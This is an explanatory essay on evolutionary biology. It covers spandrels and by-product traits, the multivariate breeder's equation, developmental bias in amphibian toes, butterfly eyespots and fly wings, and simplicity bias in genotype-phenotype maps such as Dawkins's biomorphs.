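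Some snail species use the umbilicus, a hollow in the shell, for brooding, but this doesn't show that it evolved for brooding. Gould (1997, *Evolution*) imagines finding that his boomerang fits neatly into the arched space of his living room. It would be silly to conclude that the builder made the space for the boomerang. Thousands of snail species have an umbilicus and do nothing much with it.

Family trees give better evidence than this count, because thousands of related species may have inherited the hollow from one ancestor. Monthly Review (2005) quotes a later book in which Gould reported that brooders appear on only a few late branches of the snail family tree. If the hollow had evolved for brooding, we would expect brooders near the root.

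In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for a trait that selection built for its present role and for any trait that is useful now. They proposed "exaptation" for a trait that organisms put to a new use. An exaptation need not begin as a by-product. Feathers, for example, probably first kept small dinosaurs warm, and birds later used them to fly.

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked this argument in a 1997 letter to The New York Review of Books. He asked who or what does the co-opting. He argued that a snail that broods its eggs in the hollow needs a suitable anatomy and nervous system, which natural selection must have supplied. Gould replied that he had always said so, but that this doesn't explain why the hollow existed. The two explanations are compatible because they cover different periods in the snail's history.

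Pinker's stronger argument was that an eye has so many precisely arranged parts that it would be an astonishing coincidence if it arose as a by-product of something else. Gould agreed that selection is the only known cause of complex, workable design. By-product explanations are therefore most plausible for simple features, such as a hollow or a colour, and least plausible for organs whose parts have to work together.

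The hollow is also less inevitable than Gould suggested. It closes if the snail winds the tube tightly enough, and many snails have no open hollow. The hollow's size can also evolve, perhaps for reasons unrelated to eggs. In *Functional constraints on coiling geometry and aperture inclination in gastropods*, Noshita, Asami and Ubukata (2012) calculated which shells would combine a stable posture with efficient construction, and their results were consistent with the range of shapes in 359 living species. Selection for balance could therefore alter the hollow by changing how the shell coils.

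### Correlation rather than frequency

A by-product, like the blue pigment that came with form A, spreads because it is linked to a favoured trait, even if few genotypes produce it.

Suppose a snail and a clam each have 1,000 possible genotypes, and 100 of them make a large shell. In the snail, all 100 large shells have a groove and none of the small ones do. Only 10% of genotypes make a groove, but if selection favours large shells, every snail will end up with one as a by-product. In the clam, 900 of the 1,000 genotypes make a groove, including 90 of the 100 that make large shells. Selection for size doesn't make the clam's groove more common. It is common because most genotypes make it.

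*Splendor and misery of adaptation* describes Gould and Lewontin's case as purely qualitative. Quantitative genetics can supply the missing numbers. In 1979, the year of the spandrels paper, Russell Lande published a way to calculate how selection on one trait changes others. Biologists now call it the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries give each trait's heritable variation, and the other entries show how much the genes that increase one trait also increase another.

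Take the lengths of an animal's front and back legs, and let

G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and β = (1, 0).

Selection favours longer front legs and is indifferent to the back ones. The changes are

front legs: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1

back legs: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8

The back legs grow 80% as much as the front legs, although longer back legs bring no benefit. A biologist who saw only the result might look for a reason the animal needed them.

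The spandrels paper describes a real case. Lande's experiments on mice showed that when selection acts on body size alone, the brain grows as roughly the 0.35th power of the body. If the body doubles in weight, the brain becomes about 27% heavier without any selection for a larger brain. Gould had once tried to explain a similar relationship within species as an adaptation, but by the time of the spandrels paper he thought it probably needed no such explanation.

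A trait can even change in the direction selection opposes. If longer back legs are somewhat harmful, so that β = (1, −0.5), the front legs lengthen by 0.6 and the back legs still lengthen by 0.3. Stronger selection against longer back legs, with β = (1, −0.8), keeps their length constant, but the front legs then lengthen by only 0.36. The correlation slows the separate evolution of the two traits but doesn't prevent it.

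If the correlation were perfect, with 1 in every position of G, both pairs of legs would always change by the same amount and selection could not separate them. The triangles of San Marco are like this, because no one can build the arches without them. Most correlations between biological traits are weaker, so Gould's "necessary" by-products are an extreme case.

The equation doesn't contain phenotype frequencies, but both kinds of argument can apply to G. If most mutations that lengthen the front legs also lengthen the back ones, they will keep renewing the correlation between the two. But G describes the variation in one population at one time, so predictions over many generations depend on how long the correlation lasts. Biologists have investigated this by trying to break such correlations in experiments. The same logic applies to neural networks, where fine-tuning for one behaviour can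 change others.

### The building and its critics

The San Marco example has problems of its own. The curved triangles under a dome are properly called pendentives, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that they were a choice, because the builders could have supported the dome on brackets or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners.

In *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, Steadman reports that Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, replied that Dennett's alternatives would have worked only for much smaller domes. But Mark also said that pendentives carry the dome's weight to the columns, so they aren't leftover space. Heavy masonry behind them keeps the dome from pushing the columns outwards.

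Mark's reply supports the claim that this dome needed its triangles but undermines the claim that they are by-products, because they hold up the dome. The warning about later use still applies, since nobody built the triangles to display evangelists.

Steadman considers all this tangential to the biology, but Olson (2019) finds a similar weakness there. Biologists reported almost no examples of spandrels in the primary literature in the forty years after the paper appeared. By that standard, the idea has been much more useful for criticizing explanations than for providing them.

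### What a by-product claim has to prove

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, defended replacing one adaptive explanation with another, because scientists in every field try a new hypothesis when the old one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn. William Harvey asked why veins have valves, which helped him discover the circulation of the blood. He might not have pursued the question if he had accepted that the valves were a by-product.

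Mayr also gave an example of how to test for adaptation. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal or bird often evolve similar bristles, and the bristles match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can infer features of the host from a new flea. If the bristles were only a by-product of the flea's own growth, we would not expect them to match the host's hair.

Mayr's rule for when to stop looking for an adaptive explanation is less convincing. He thought biologists should attribute a trait to chance only after every attempt to explain it by selection had failed, since they can show that selection would favour a trait but can probably never prove that chance produced it. But biologists can always think of another adaptive story, so the attempts need never end. His reason also doesn't apply to by-products of selection, which aren't products of chance. Lande's calculation,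 for example, predicts how much a mouse's brain should grow, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, argued that the stories Gould and Lewontin mocked were ordinary hypotheses awaiting tests. Biologists had found powerful new ideas about social behaviour and proposed explanations faster than they could test them. He added that many papers citing the spandrels paper consider its alternatives to adaptation, reject them for the trait being studied and settle on adaptation. This could mean that the alternatives are usually wrong, or that biologists mostly study traits that look useful.

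Gould didn't always meet the standard he set for others. He argued that reading must be a by-product of a large brain, because the brain reached its present size tens of thousands of years before anyone could write, and the dates support this. But he also suggested that religion is largely a by-product, because large brains made people aware that they would die. For this he relied on an old conjecture of Freud's, which is the kind of plausible story he had criticized since 1979.

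Calling a trait a by-product is a claim about its history, so it needs evidence too. Biologists have to identify the trait that selection favoured, show that the two traits were correlated in the ancestors, and check that the correlation was strong enough to produce the observed change. Finding no use for a trait isn't enough, because its use may be unknown or may have disappeared.

Anderson and Allmon (2018), in *When domes are spandrels*, set out a method for testing spandrel hypotheses. They applied it to the walls that turritellids, a family of sea snails, build across the inside of their tall, narrow shells. They first examined the functions proposed for these walls, and none held up under close scrutiny.

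### The human chin

Modern humans are the only primates with a true chin, a bony projection below the lower front teeth. Even Neanderthals lacked one. Biologists have proposed that it strengthens the jaw for chewing, helps with speech or attracts mates. According to *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*, a botanical study that discusses spandrels in general, others often consider the chin a by-product, perhaps of our teeth and jaw muscles shrinking.

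Gould and Lewontin used the chin to ask what counts as a trait. The upper part of the lower jaw holds the teeth, and the lower part forms the jaw's base. Each part has its own pattern of growth. A chin appears when the base projects further than the part above it, so it may be a result of how the two parts grow rather than a separate trait.

The breeder's equation shows how a chin could appear without selection for one. Here the two traits are how far forward the tooth-bearing part and the base extend, and G is the same as before. If selection favours only a shorter tooth-bearing part, then β = (−1, 0). The tooth-bearing part moves back by 1 and the base by only 0.8, so a chin begins to form because the base projects 0.2 further relative to the tooth-bearing part, although neither has grown forward.

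If selection had favored the projection itself, with β = (−1, 1), the tooth-bearing part would move back by 0.2 and the base would move forward by 0.2. In principle, biologists could distinguish the two histories by measuring how each part moved, but the interpretation depends on G. If the two parts were uncorrelated, the retreat of both would mean that selection had acted on both. Nobody can measure G in an extinct population, so researchers have to estimate it from living species.

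The evidence gives the chewing hypothesis little support. In *The ontogeny of the chin* (2015), Nathan Holton and colleagues followed the growth of jaws from early childhood to adulthood. If the chin exists to strengthen the jaw, the jaw should resist bending better as the chin develops. They found little sign of this, and young children with hardly any chin had relatively strong jaws.

In the same year James Pampush published *Selection played a role in the evolution of the human chin*, which compared the angle of the front of the jaw across primates and found that it had changed unusually fast in the human lineage. This speed is evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the chin, because a by-product can also change quickly when selection acts strongly on a correlated trait. In 2016 Pampush and David Daegling reviewed a century of proposed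 explanations for the chin and found theoretical or empirical faults in all of them, including those that treat it as a by-product.

The most direct test so far supports Gould and Lewontin. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (2026), Noreen von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues compared the skulls and jaws of humans and other apes. They found evidence that selection had acted directly on some parts of the human skull, but most features of the chin region fitted the by-product explanation better. This is stronger evidence than the failure of the chewing hypothesis because it tests where selection acted. The question remains open, though, because the study uses correlations in living humans and other apes to reconstruct what happened in their ancestors.

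### From "not everything" to "not an explanation"

Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further. They accepted that species evolved from common ancestors, but denied that natural selection explains why organisms have the traits they do.

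Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued partly that development and physics limit which forms can arise, but their main argument was philosophical and began with by-products. If two traits always occur together, animals with one leave exactly as many offspring as animals with the other, so reproductive success can't reveal which trait selection favoured. A human breeder can select for one of them because she has it in mind, but nature has no mind. A general law about which traits succeed could also identify the favoured one, but they thought there were no such laws, because success depends too much on circumstances. They concluded that the theory of natural selection can't determine which trait was selected *for*, and therefore can't explain either trait.

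The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied in the *Boston Review* that causes can determine which of two linked traits was selected for, without a mind being involved. Every heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. Selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce, and biologists can investigate which traits do.

The breeder's equation makes the same distinction. β measures the direct effect of each trait, and Δz includes the effects of correlation. When the correlation is 0.8, some animals have long front legs and ordinary back legs, so biologists can compare how many offspring they and other animals leave. When the correlation is perfect, no such animals exist, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that counting offspring won't help. An experiment might still help, for instance one that alters only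 one of the traits.

Their argument is harder to answer when the two supposed traits are descriptions of the same behaviour. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. There may be no single correct answer to whether selection favoured catching flies or snapping at moving dots, but explaining the frog's evolution doesn't require one. Frogs that snapped at moving dots swallowed more flies and left more offspring.

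The argument also undermines the examples it starts from. Calling the heart's noise a by-product means saying that selection favoured the pumping and not the noise. If there were no fact about which of two linked traits selection favoured, biologists couldn't call either a by-product.

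## Which variants development produces in limbs, eyespots and wings

The breeder's equation starts from the variation that selection has left in a population, so it can't show what development originally produced.

*Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson, 1994) describes an experiment that the biologist Pere Alberch imagined in 1982. The members of one species are plotted by two measurements, such as the length and width of a wing, and form a cluster with empty space around it. They then breed for many generations with random mating, no competition and as many mutations as possible. Their descendants will spread into the empty space if selection had kept it empty, but most of it will stay empty if development can't produce the missing forms.

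Developmental bias is the tendency of development to produce some variants more often than others. To measure it, biologists try to remove the effects of selection, which they can do almost but not completely. They disturb embryos and record what grows. They collect new mutations in small inbred lines, where chance matters more than fitness and many harmful mutations persist. They compare the left and right sides of one animal, which share the same genes and surroundings, so small random differences between the sides come from accidents of growth.

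### Constraints on form and on adaptation

In a 1985 paper, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues, including Alberch, Kauffman and Lande, defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" that results from how the developmental system is built or how it works. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, find the paper divided on how much such constraints matter. Maynard Smith and his colleagues were sure that constraints play a significant role in evolution, but they urged extreme caution in attributing any particular trend to them.

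A developmental system that rarely produces some variants must produce others more often. In *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, Brigandt therefore treats constraint and evolvability, the ability to produce workable new variation, as two aspects of one phenomenon.

The definition doesn't mention fitness. Amundson separates two meanings of "constraint" that biologists had confused. A constraint on form means development rarely or never produces certain shapes. A constraint on adaptation means an organism is less fit than it would be if development could produce those shapes.

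Leaf arrangement shows the difference between constraints on form and constraints on adaptation. In 1988 Karl Niklas concluded from simulations that leaf arrangement isn't strictly a developmental constraint, because longer gaps between leaves or a different tilt can make up for any light lost. Amundson replies that the arrangement does constrain form, because the plant still can't change it. Niklas had shown only that it need not constrain adaptation.

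Proving a constraint on adaptation requires knowing that a missing form would do better. For example, four-limbed animals have a single bone in the upper arm, and nobody can say whether two would be better. A constraint on form is easier to investigate because biologists only have to find out what development produces. The premise of a frequency-bias argument, that some outcomes are easier to reach than others, requires only a constraint on form.

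### Missing toes in frogs and salamanders

Frogs and salamanders have repeatedly lost toes during evolution. Frogs tend to lose the first toe, which corresponds to our big toe, while salamanders tend to lose the fifth, or both the fourth and fifth.

In experiments published in 1983 and 1985, Alberch and Emily Gale treated the limb buds of frog and salamander embryos with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The buds grew with fewer cells, and the feet often lacked toes. Frogs usually lost the first toe and salamanders the fifth and fourth, the same toes that each group has usually lost in evolution. The loss of individual toe bones also largely matched the evolutionary pattern, though less exactly.

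Alberch and Gale explained both results with the rule that the last toes to form are the first to disappear. A frog's foot forms its first toe last, while a salamander's foot forms the toes on the other side last. A bud with too few cells runs out of them before it forms those toes.

An explanation based only on selection would have to show why losing the inner toe suits frogs and losing the outer toes suits salamanders, whereas the developmental rule covers both groups. The rule doesn't explain why the limb buds became smaller, though, and selection may well have been responsible. If selection favoured a smaller body, for instance, the missing toe could be a by-product.

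The experiment also suggests a frequency-bias argument. Mutations that slow cell division or change how cells stick together or move can all leave a bud with fewer cells, so many different mutations would remove the same toe. But Alberch and Gale disturbed the embryos with a drug and did not count mutations, so they showed which toe is easiest to lose but not how much easier.

Frietson Galis and colleagues disputed their account, arguing that evolution removes toes by destroying rudiments that have already formed, and that most vertebrates keep five digits because the genes involved have other essential effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Galis explains why selection can't easily change the number of toes, whereas Alberch wanted to know which toe is lost when the number does change. Even if an embryo begins to form a toe and then loses it, a shortage of cells could still have the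 most effect on the last toe to form.

Extra toes offer some support for Alberch. In cats, several mutations keep cells dividing in the part of the paw where the last toes form, and the paw usually gains toes on the inner side.

### The logic of monsters

Alberch extended this reasoning to severe malformations in a 1989 essay, *The Logic of Monsters*. Two-headed vertebrates are occasionally born, but three-headed ones apparently never are. Similar malformations appear in guinea pigs and humans. Since most such animals die without offspring, selection can't have produced their shapes step by step. Alberch concluded that these regularities come from the rules of development.

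He pictured these rules as a map. Suppose a form depends on two quantities, such as the number of cells and the speed at which a signal spreads. Each point stands for one pair of values, and each form occupies a region. A form with a large region is stable because most small changes leave the embryo inside that region. Near a border, a small change can produce a completely different form. Two species with the same normal form may therefore tend to produce different monsters if they sit near different borders.

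Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024) accept in *The logic of monsters* that malformations reveal how development works, but doubt that they reveal what it would produce without selection. They object that there is no unbiased development to compare with, and that selection also acts inside the embryo. For example, vertebrate embryos need a protein called Sonic hedgehog to lay out the spinal cord, and those with too little of it die, probably in every environment. Biologists see only the malformed animals that survive long enough to grow to a noticeable size, so some of the forms they never see may arise and die early.

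Researchers can partly test this objection by looking for the missing forms in younger embryos. Cao and colleagues raise another problem that is harder to get around. Selection shaped the ancestors of every malformed animal, and so influenced which malformations their descendants can have. Although Alberch's argument shows that selection didn't favour two-headed guinea pigs, it doesn't show that the developmental system that produces them arose without selection.

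Cao and colleagues recommend studying embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, because these take many forms that natural embryos don't. One kind begins as a ball of cells and lengthens into something like a trunk. If researchers add a gel of the material that normally surrounds cells, the structure also forms a neural tube and the blocks of tissue that become muscles and vertebrae. Some limits on form therefore depend on an embryo's surroundings as well as its cells. The most complete of these structures usually develop successfully in only 0.1% to 2% of attempts, perhaps because longer development has more chances to fail.

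### Eyespots that selection could and couldn't separate

A more direct way to test a constraint is to select for the forms it should prevent. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has several eyespots on its wings, each with coloured rings around a white centre. The eyespots develop by the same process, and a butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, so selection might have trouble changing them separately.

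In 2002 Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported an experiment on two butterfly forewing eyespots whose sizes tend to vary together. For 25 generations they selected some lines for two larger or two smaller eyespots, and others for one larger and one smaller. The eyespots changed readily in every direction, including those that went against the correlation. Beldade and colleagues concluded that natural selection, more than any internal constraint, had shaped the existing variety of eyespots.

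Cerisse Allen and colleagues got a different result for colour in 2008. They again selected on pairs of eyespots, this time for more gold or more black. The eyespots changed quickly when both were selected for the same colour, but did not change when one was selected for more gold and the other for more black.

Size and colour had looked equally flexible at the start because the correlation between eyespots was similar for both traits. If both correlations were 0.8, the breeder's equation would predict that changing two eyespots in opposite directions is nine times slower than changing them together, but still possible. That prediction roughly fits size but fails for colour. Measurements of existing variation can therefore miss a constraint that selection reveals.

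The centre of each eyespot sends out a chemical signal, and the surrounding cells take on a colour according to how much of it reaches them. The signal's strength can differ between eyespots, so each can have its own size. The cells' response to the signal is shared across the whole wing surface, so a mutation that alters it changes the colours of all the eyespots together.

Neither experiment shows what is possible over millions of years. In 2020 Oskar Brattström and colleagues surveyed the wider group of butterflies to which *Bicyclus* belongs. In most of them, eyespots on the same wing surface had similar colours, as the colour experiment would suggest, but in the genus *Heteropsis* they differed. That lineage had evolved a new way to control each eyespot's colours separately, which removed a long-lasting constraint, and its wing patterns had then diversified.

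### What mutations do to a fly's wing

Biologists can find the same points on the wings of many fly species, where veins cross one another or meet the wing's edge. If they record the positions of about a dozen of these points and remove differences in the wings' size and position, each wing shape becomes a list of numbers. They can then measure how much mutation changes the shape in each direction, for example by moving two veins apart or shifting a cross-vein towards the tip. For a continuous trait like this, the amount of variation in each direction takes the place of phenotype frequency.

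*Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, 2017) compared the variation that new mutations cause in the wings of *Drosophila melanogaster* with the differences among species, using more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. The two were almost proportional, so species had diverged most in the wing traits that mutation varied most.

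This predicts that species should differ more in the position of the cross-vein than in other respects, but not whether a given species will have it nearer the tip or nearer the body.

Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, repeated the comparison without relying on mutations. They studied sepsids, small flies whose ancestors separated from those of *Drosophila* about 64 million years ago. They measured both wings of 87 *Sepsis punctum* males, each wing twice, and used the random differences between left and right to measure developmental accidents. They tested how well these differences predicted other kinds of variation.

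| What the left–right differences had to predict | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Genetic differences within *Sepsis punctum* | 83% |
| Divergence among 36 kinds of sepsid | 77% |
| Effects of new mutations in *Drosophila melanogaster* | 76% |
| Divergence among *Drosophila* and its relatives | 38% |

Each of these figures comes from a comparison along only 9 or 12 directions, but the agreement is still remarkable because accidents in the growth of one species predicted the effects of mutations in a very distant relative. Rohner and Berger suggest that part of the pattern arises because the upper and lower surfaces of the wing develop separately and later fold together, so the long veins on each must line up precisely. The cross-veins form afterwards and have more freedom to vary.

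Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, found the same pattern in photographs and drawings of 933 species from 43 families, spanning 185 million years of evolution. The correlations were 0.89 for mutations and 0.87 for left–right differences. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a similar match for the size of nematode embryos over 100 million years.

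### Far slower than mutation allows

These results look like strong evidence that the supply of variation steers evolution. The speed of evolution complicates that conclusion.

If chance alone changed the wings, the variance among lineages would grow by 2V each generation, where V is the variance that new mutations add. Rohner and Berger assumed one generation a year, which underestimates the expected change because most of these flies have more. Even so, the divergence over 185 million years was about 10,000 times smaller than expected in every direction they examined.

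So even the directions with the least mutational variation had far more than the observed divergence required, and a shortage of mutations can't easily explain why the wings diverged so little in those directions. Differences within species are also hard to explain by the supply of variation. The wings of northern and southern populations of *Sepsis punctum* differ mainly in relative width, although development produces comparatively little variation in width.

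Houle and colleagues raised a possibility that could explain both the slow pace of wing evolution and its match with mutation. Most mutations that alter the wing may also damage something else. Selection would then remove them whatever their effect on flight, leaving only a small fraction available for evolution. The wings would still diverge most where mutation supplies the most variation, provided that a similar fraction is usable in every direction.

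Rohner and Berger looked for such damage in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum*. They found no evidence that lines with unusual wings survived less well, grew more slowly or laid fewer eggs, although the experiment could have missed small effects. But in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) counted 91,632 offspring of 2,110 fruit flies and found that flies with unusual wings had fewer offspring. The effect was about ten times stronger in males, and the sepsid experiment had not measured how well males competed for mates.

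These flies lived in small vials, where they hardly needed to fly, and 29 flies that lacked cross-veins altogether had no fewer offspring than others. Brändén and De Lisle therefore think that selection acted against other effects of the same mutations, not against the wing shapes themselves.

They also calculated whether selection of this strength could account for the slow divergence. If selection pulls every species towards the same average shape while chance pushes them apart, the variance among species settles at

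G / (2Nα)

where G is the genetic variance within a species, α is the strength of the pull, and N is the effective population size, which measures how weakly chance acts. With their estimate of α, the formula gives the observed divergence when N is about 140. Without this selection, N would have to be nearly 20 million.

An N of 140 is low. Some wild and laboratory populations come close to it, but estimates for *Drosophila melanogaster* can exceed a million. The calculation also implies that a species loses half of any departure from the average in about 4,000 generations, yet related flies have kept their family resemblances for millions of years. Brändén and De Lisle offer the calculation to show that ordinary selection can be strong enough, and don't claim that all flies share one ideal wing.

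Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a simpler version, in which selection acts only on wing size. Because most mutations affect size and shape together, selection against the wrong size also removes many changes in shape. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, using the mutational effects that Houle and colleagues had measured. Shape diverged in proportion to mutation, as in real flies, but about 100 times more slowly than without selection.

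That is still well short of a 10,000-fold slowdown, although stronger selection on size would bring the simulation closer. Real flies provide some independent evidence that selection removes variation in size most strongly. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genetic variation in wing size equals about 72 generations' worth of new mutations, compared with 347 for a typical shape trait.

### Did selection shape the variation?

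The explanations so far take the effects of mutations as given. But development evolves too, and selection may have changed which variants it produces.

Suppose a larger wing works well only if its veins also shift in a certain way. Selection will favour flies whose wing size and veins change together, and it may also favour developmental systems that link the two. Later mutations would then tend to produce the combinations that had worked in the past. Species would diverge in the same directions because selection permits only those. The effects of mutations would therefore predict how species diverge, even though the supply of mutations hadn't determined the direction.

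Uller's *Developmental bias and evolution* describes how, in models of gene networks, selection can shape which traits mutations change together. If warm water is usually also acidic, selection connects the genes that help an animal cope with heat to those that help it cope with acid. Random mutations in the network then tend to change both traits together. This requires no foresight. It works as long as future environments resemble past ones, but it leaves the population poorly prepared for an entirely new kind of change.

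Rohner and Berger cautiously favour an explanation of this kind for fly wings. Across 127 species with known wing sizes, shape changed consistently with size, and both developmental accidents and evolution produced unusually large variation in that same direction. But size accounted for only 13% of the differences in shape, and most of the match between development and evolution remained when they removed its effect. Theorists also disagree about how easily selection can reshape the effects of mutations, and some models require quite restrictive conditions.

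The 2026 studies are evidence against a simple version of this idea. If selection had made development variable in the directions where variation does little harm, selection should now be weakest in those directions. Brändén and De Lisle found that selection was strongest there, and they think development itself probably explains why some directions vary more than others. Cai points out that mutations change the wing mainly in one direction, while the genetic variation that survives in populations is spread more evenly. If selection had favored the same combinations that mutation produces, the surviving variation should have stayed similar to the variation from new mutations.

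Both tests concern present-day selection in *Drosophila*, which may differ from the selection that acted when fly wings first evolved. Sepsids and *Drosophila* could agree closely because they inherited the same developmental bias from their common ancestor, or because selection maintained it in both, since their wings have to do the same job. Biologists have measured the effects of new mutations on wing shape in very few species. If these effects differed between flies that use their wings differently, that would be much better evidence that selection shaped them.

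## How many genotypes give each form

For short molecules and simple computer models of development, researchers can list every genotype with the form it produces, then count how many genotypes give each form. Nobody can do this for the wing of a fly. Richard Dawkins invented one of the computer models for a different purpose, to show how much natural selection can achieve.

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins used a program that draws branching figures, which he called biomorphs. He could steer a figure towards a shape he wanted in fairly few generations by repeatedly choosing among its mutants. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024), Martin, Camargo and Louis studied which biomorphs mutation tends to produce before anyone selects among them.

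### Nine genes and 46 million genotypes

A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. The program that draws it starts with one vertical line. From the end of that line it draws two lines that mirror each other, then two more from the end of each of those, and so on. The first eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of drawing.

Martin and colleagues let each of the first eight genes take seven values, from −3 to 3, and the ninth take eight values, from 1 to 8. That gives 7⁸ × 8 = 46,118,408 genotypes, and they drew the biomorph for every one.

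They also had to decide when two drawings count as the same form. Dawkins had chosen by eye on a small screen, so they ignored differences too fine to see. They scaled each drawing to a grid of 30 × 30 squares and filled in a square if the total length of the lines inside it was at least a fifth of the square's side. Two genotypes give the same form if they fill the same squares. This produced about 9.8 million forms, and other grid sizes and thresholds gave similar results.

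About 9 million of these forms have only two genotypes each, while a few have around 100,000. The counts differ mainly because many genotypes contain genes the program never uses. When a biomorph is drawn in three rounds, the program doesn't use the genes for later lines, so three of the nine genes can take any value, which gives 7³ = 343 genotypes for one drawing. Reversing the sign of every sideways gene swaps left and right, which leaves a symmetrical drawing unchanged and doubles the total to 686.

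Martin and colleagues did this calculation for every number of rounds. The calculation is a simplification because it treats any change in a used gene as a new form.

| Rounds of drawing | Unused genes | Genotypes per form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,647,086 |
| 2 | 5 | 33,614 |
| 3 | 3 | 686 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 2 |

Fewer rounds also make a simpler drawing, so simple forms tend to have more genotypes. To check whether the ninth gene was the only cause, Martin and colleagues fixed it at eight rounds and counted again, and simple forms were still more frequent. For example, when the three sideways genes are zero, the other five genes have 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations, and all but one of them produce a plain vertical line.

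They measured the descriptional complexity of each form, which is roughly the length of the shortest description of its filled squares. Some forms were simple and frequent, some were simple and rare, and many were complex and rare. They found none that were both complex and frequent.

A random biomorph is still often complex, because half of all genotypes have five or more rounds and use every gene. Each complex form is rare, but there are millions of them, so together they take up a large share of the genotypes. Most of the biomorphs Dawkins discusses in his book are complex and have about two genotypes each, so the number of genotypes gives no reason to expect one of these more than another.

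### A monkey that types programs

An old thought experiment helps explain why simple forms are frequent. If a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys, its chance of typing any particular text of n characters is 1/Mⁿ. With 50 keys, the chance of typing 010101… for 1,000 characters is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹, the same as for any other text of that length.

Now suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. The 21 characters *print "01" 500 times;* produce the same 1,000-character string, and the chance of typing them is 1/M²¹, or about 1 in 5 × 10³⁵. That is still tiny, but far higher than the chance of typing the string directly. A string without any pattern has no short program, so running the text as a program makes it no more likely. Mutation is more like typing a program than typing the text itself, because it changes the instructions for growth and not the finished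 form.

The length of the shortest program that produces an object x is its Kolmogorov complexity. No method can calculate it for every object, so researchers estimate it by compression, much as a computer shrinks a file. Writing K(x) for this estimate, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, describe a limit that applies to many maps:

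P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)+b)

Here P(x) is the chance that a random genotype gives form x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the form. If a is 1 and b is 0, P(x) is at most 1 in 1,024 for a form with a complexity of 10 bits, and at most about 1 in a million for a form with 20 bits.

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists the conditions under which researchers expect this simplicity bias. The map should have many forms and many more genotypes than forms, and its rules should be simple. It also shouldn't produce outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which ordinary compression methods compress no better than random digits.

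One model breaks the rule about simple maps by multiplying a genotype of 15 binary digits by a table of 225 random numbers. The table contains far more information than the genotype, so the output depends heavily on the particular numbers in the table, and simple outputs are no more likely than complex ones.

The conditions are only a rough guide. They call for many more genotypes than forms, but biomorphs show the bias with fewer than five genotypes per form on average. The line that Martin and colleagues drew through their data to illustrate the limit is also approximate, and some forms lie above it. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* acknowledges that nobody fully understands which systems will show simplicity bias.

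The formula sets a maximum frequency but no minimum, so a simple form can be rare. A single slanted line is about as simple as a vertical one, but no biomorph genotype produces it, because every biomorph is symmetrical. In a less extreme case, Dingle and colleagues compared two shapes of 15-letter RNA with the same estimated complexity and found one about 560 times as frequent as the other. The rare shape depends on isolated single bonds, which do not form easily in RNA.

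Such exceptions can be numerous, but random genotypes seldom produce them. Dingle and colleagues calculated that all the forms at least Δ bits below the limit have a combined frequency of at most about 2^(1−Δ). Forms whose frequency is about a thousandth of the limit or less have a Δ of at least 10, so together they account for at most about 0.2% of genotypes. The formula therefore describes fairly well what a random genotype is likely to produce, although it is little help in predicting whether a particular simple form will be common.

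### Why the common form arrives first

Phenotype frequency is a count over all genotypes, but a real population contains only a few of them. From one fairly common biomorph, single mutations could reach only 261 of the 9.8 million forms. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated populations to see whether phenotype frequency still predicted which forms would appear.

They first made all forms equally fit and followed 2,000 individuals for 100,000 generations. A common form appeared in about seven individuals per generation, a less common one about once every 28 generations, and a very rare one only twice in the whole run. These rates matched the genotype counts well. The high mutation rate probably contributed to the match. Each gene had a 10% chance of mutating per generation, which is unrealistically high and lets a population move quickly through the genotypes.

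The next simulation used a rate a thousand times lower and included selection. All 500 individuals began with the same form. Only two other forms could survive, and both were fitter than the starting one. About 690 genotypes gave the more common of these two forms, and about 42 gave the rarer one, which was the fittest of the three.

The numbers of genotypes that give the two forms differ by a factor of about 16, but mutations of the starting form produced the common form about 51 times as often as the rare one. So the position of a form's genotypes mattered as well as their number. At these rates, the common form arises about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 11,700.

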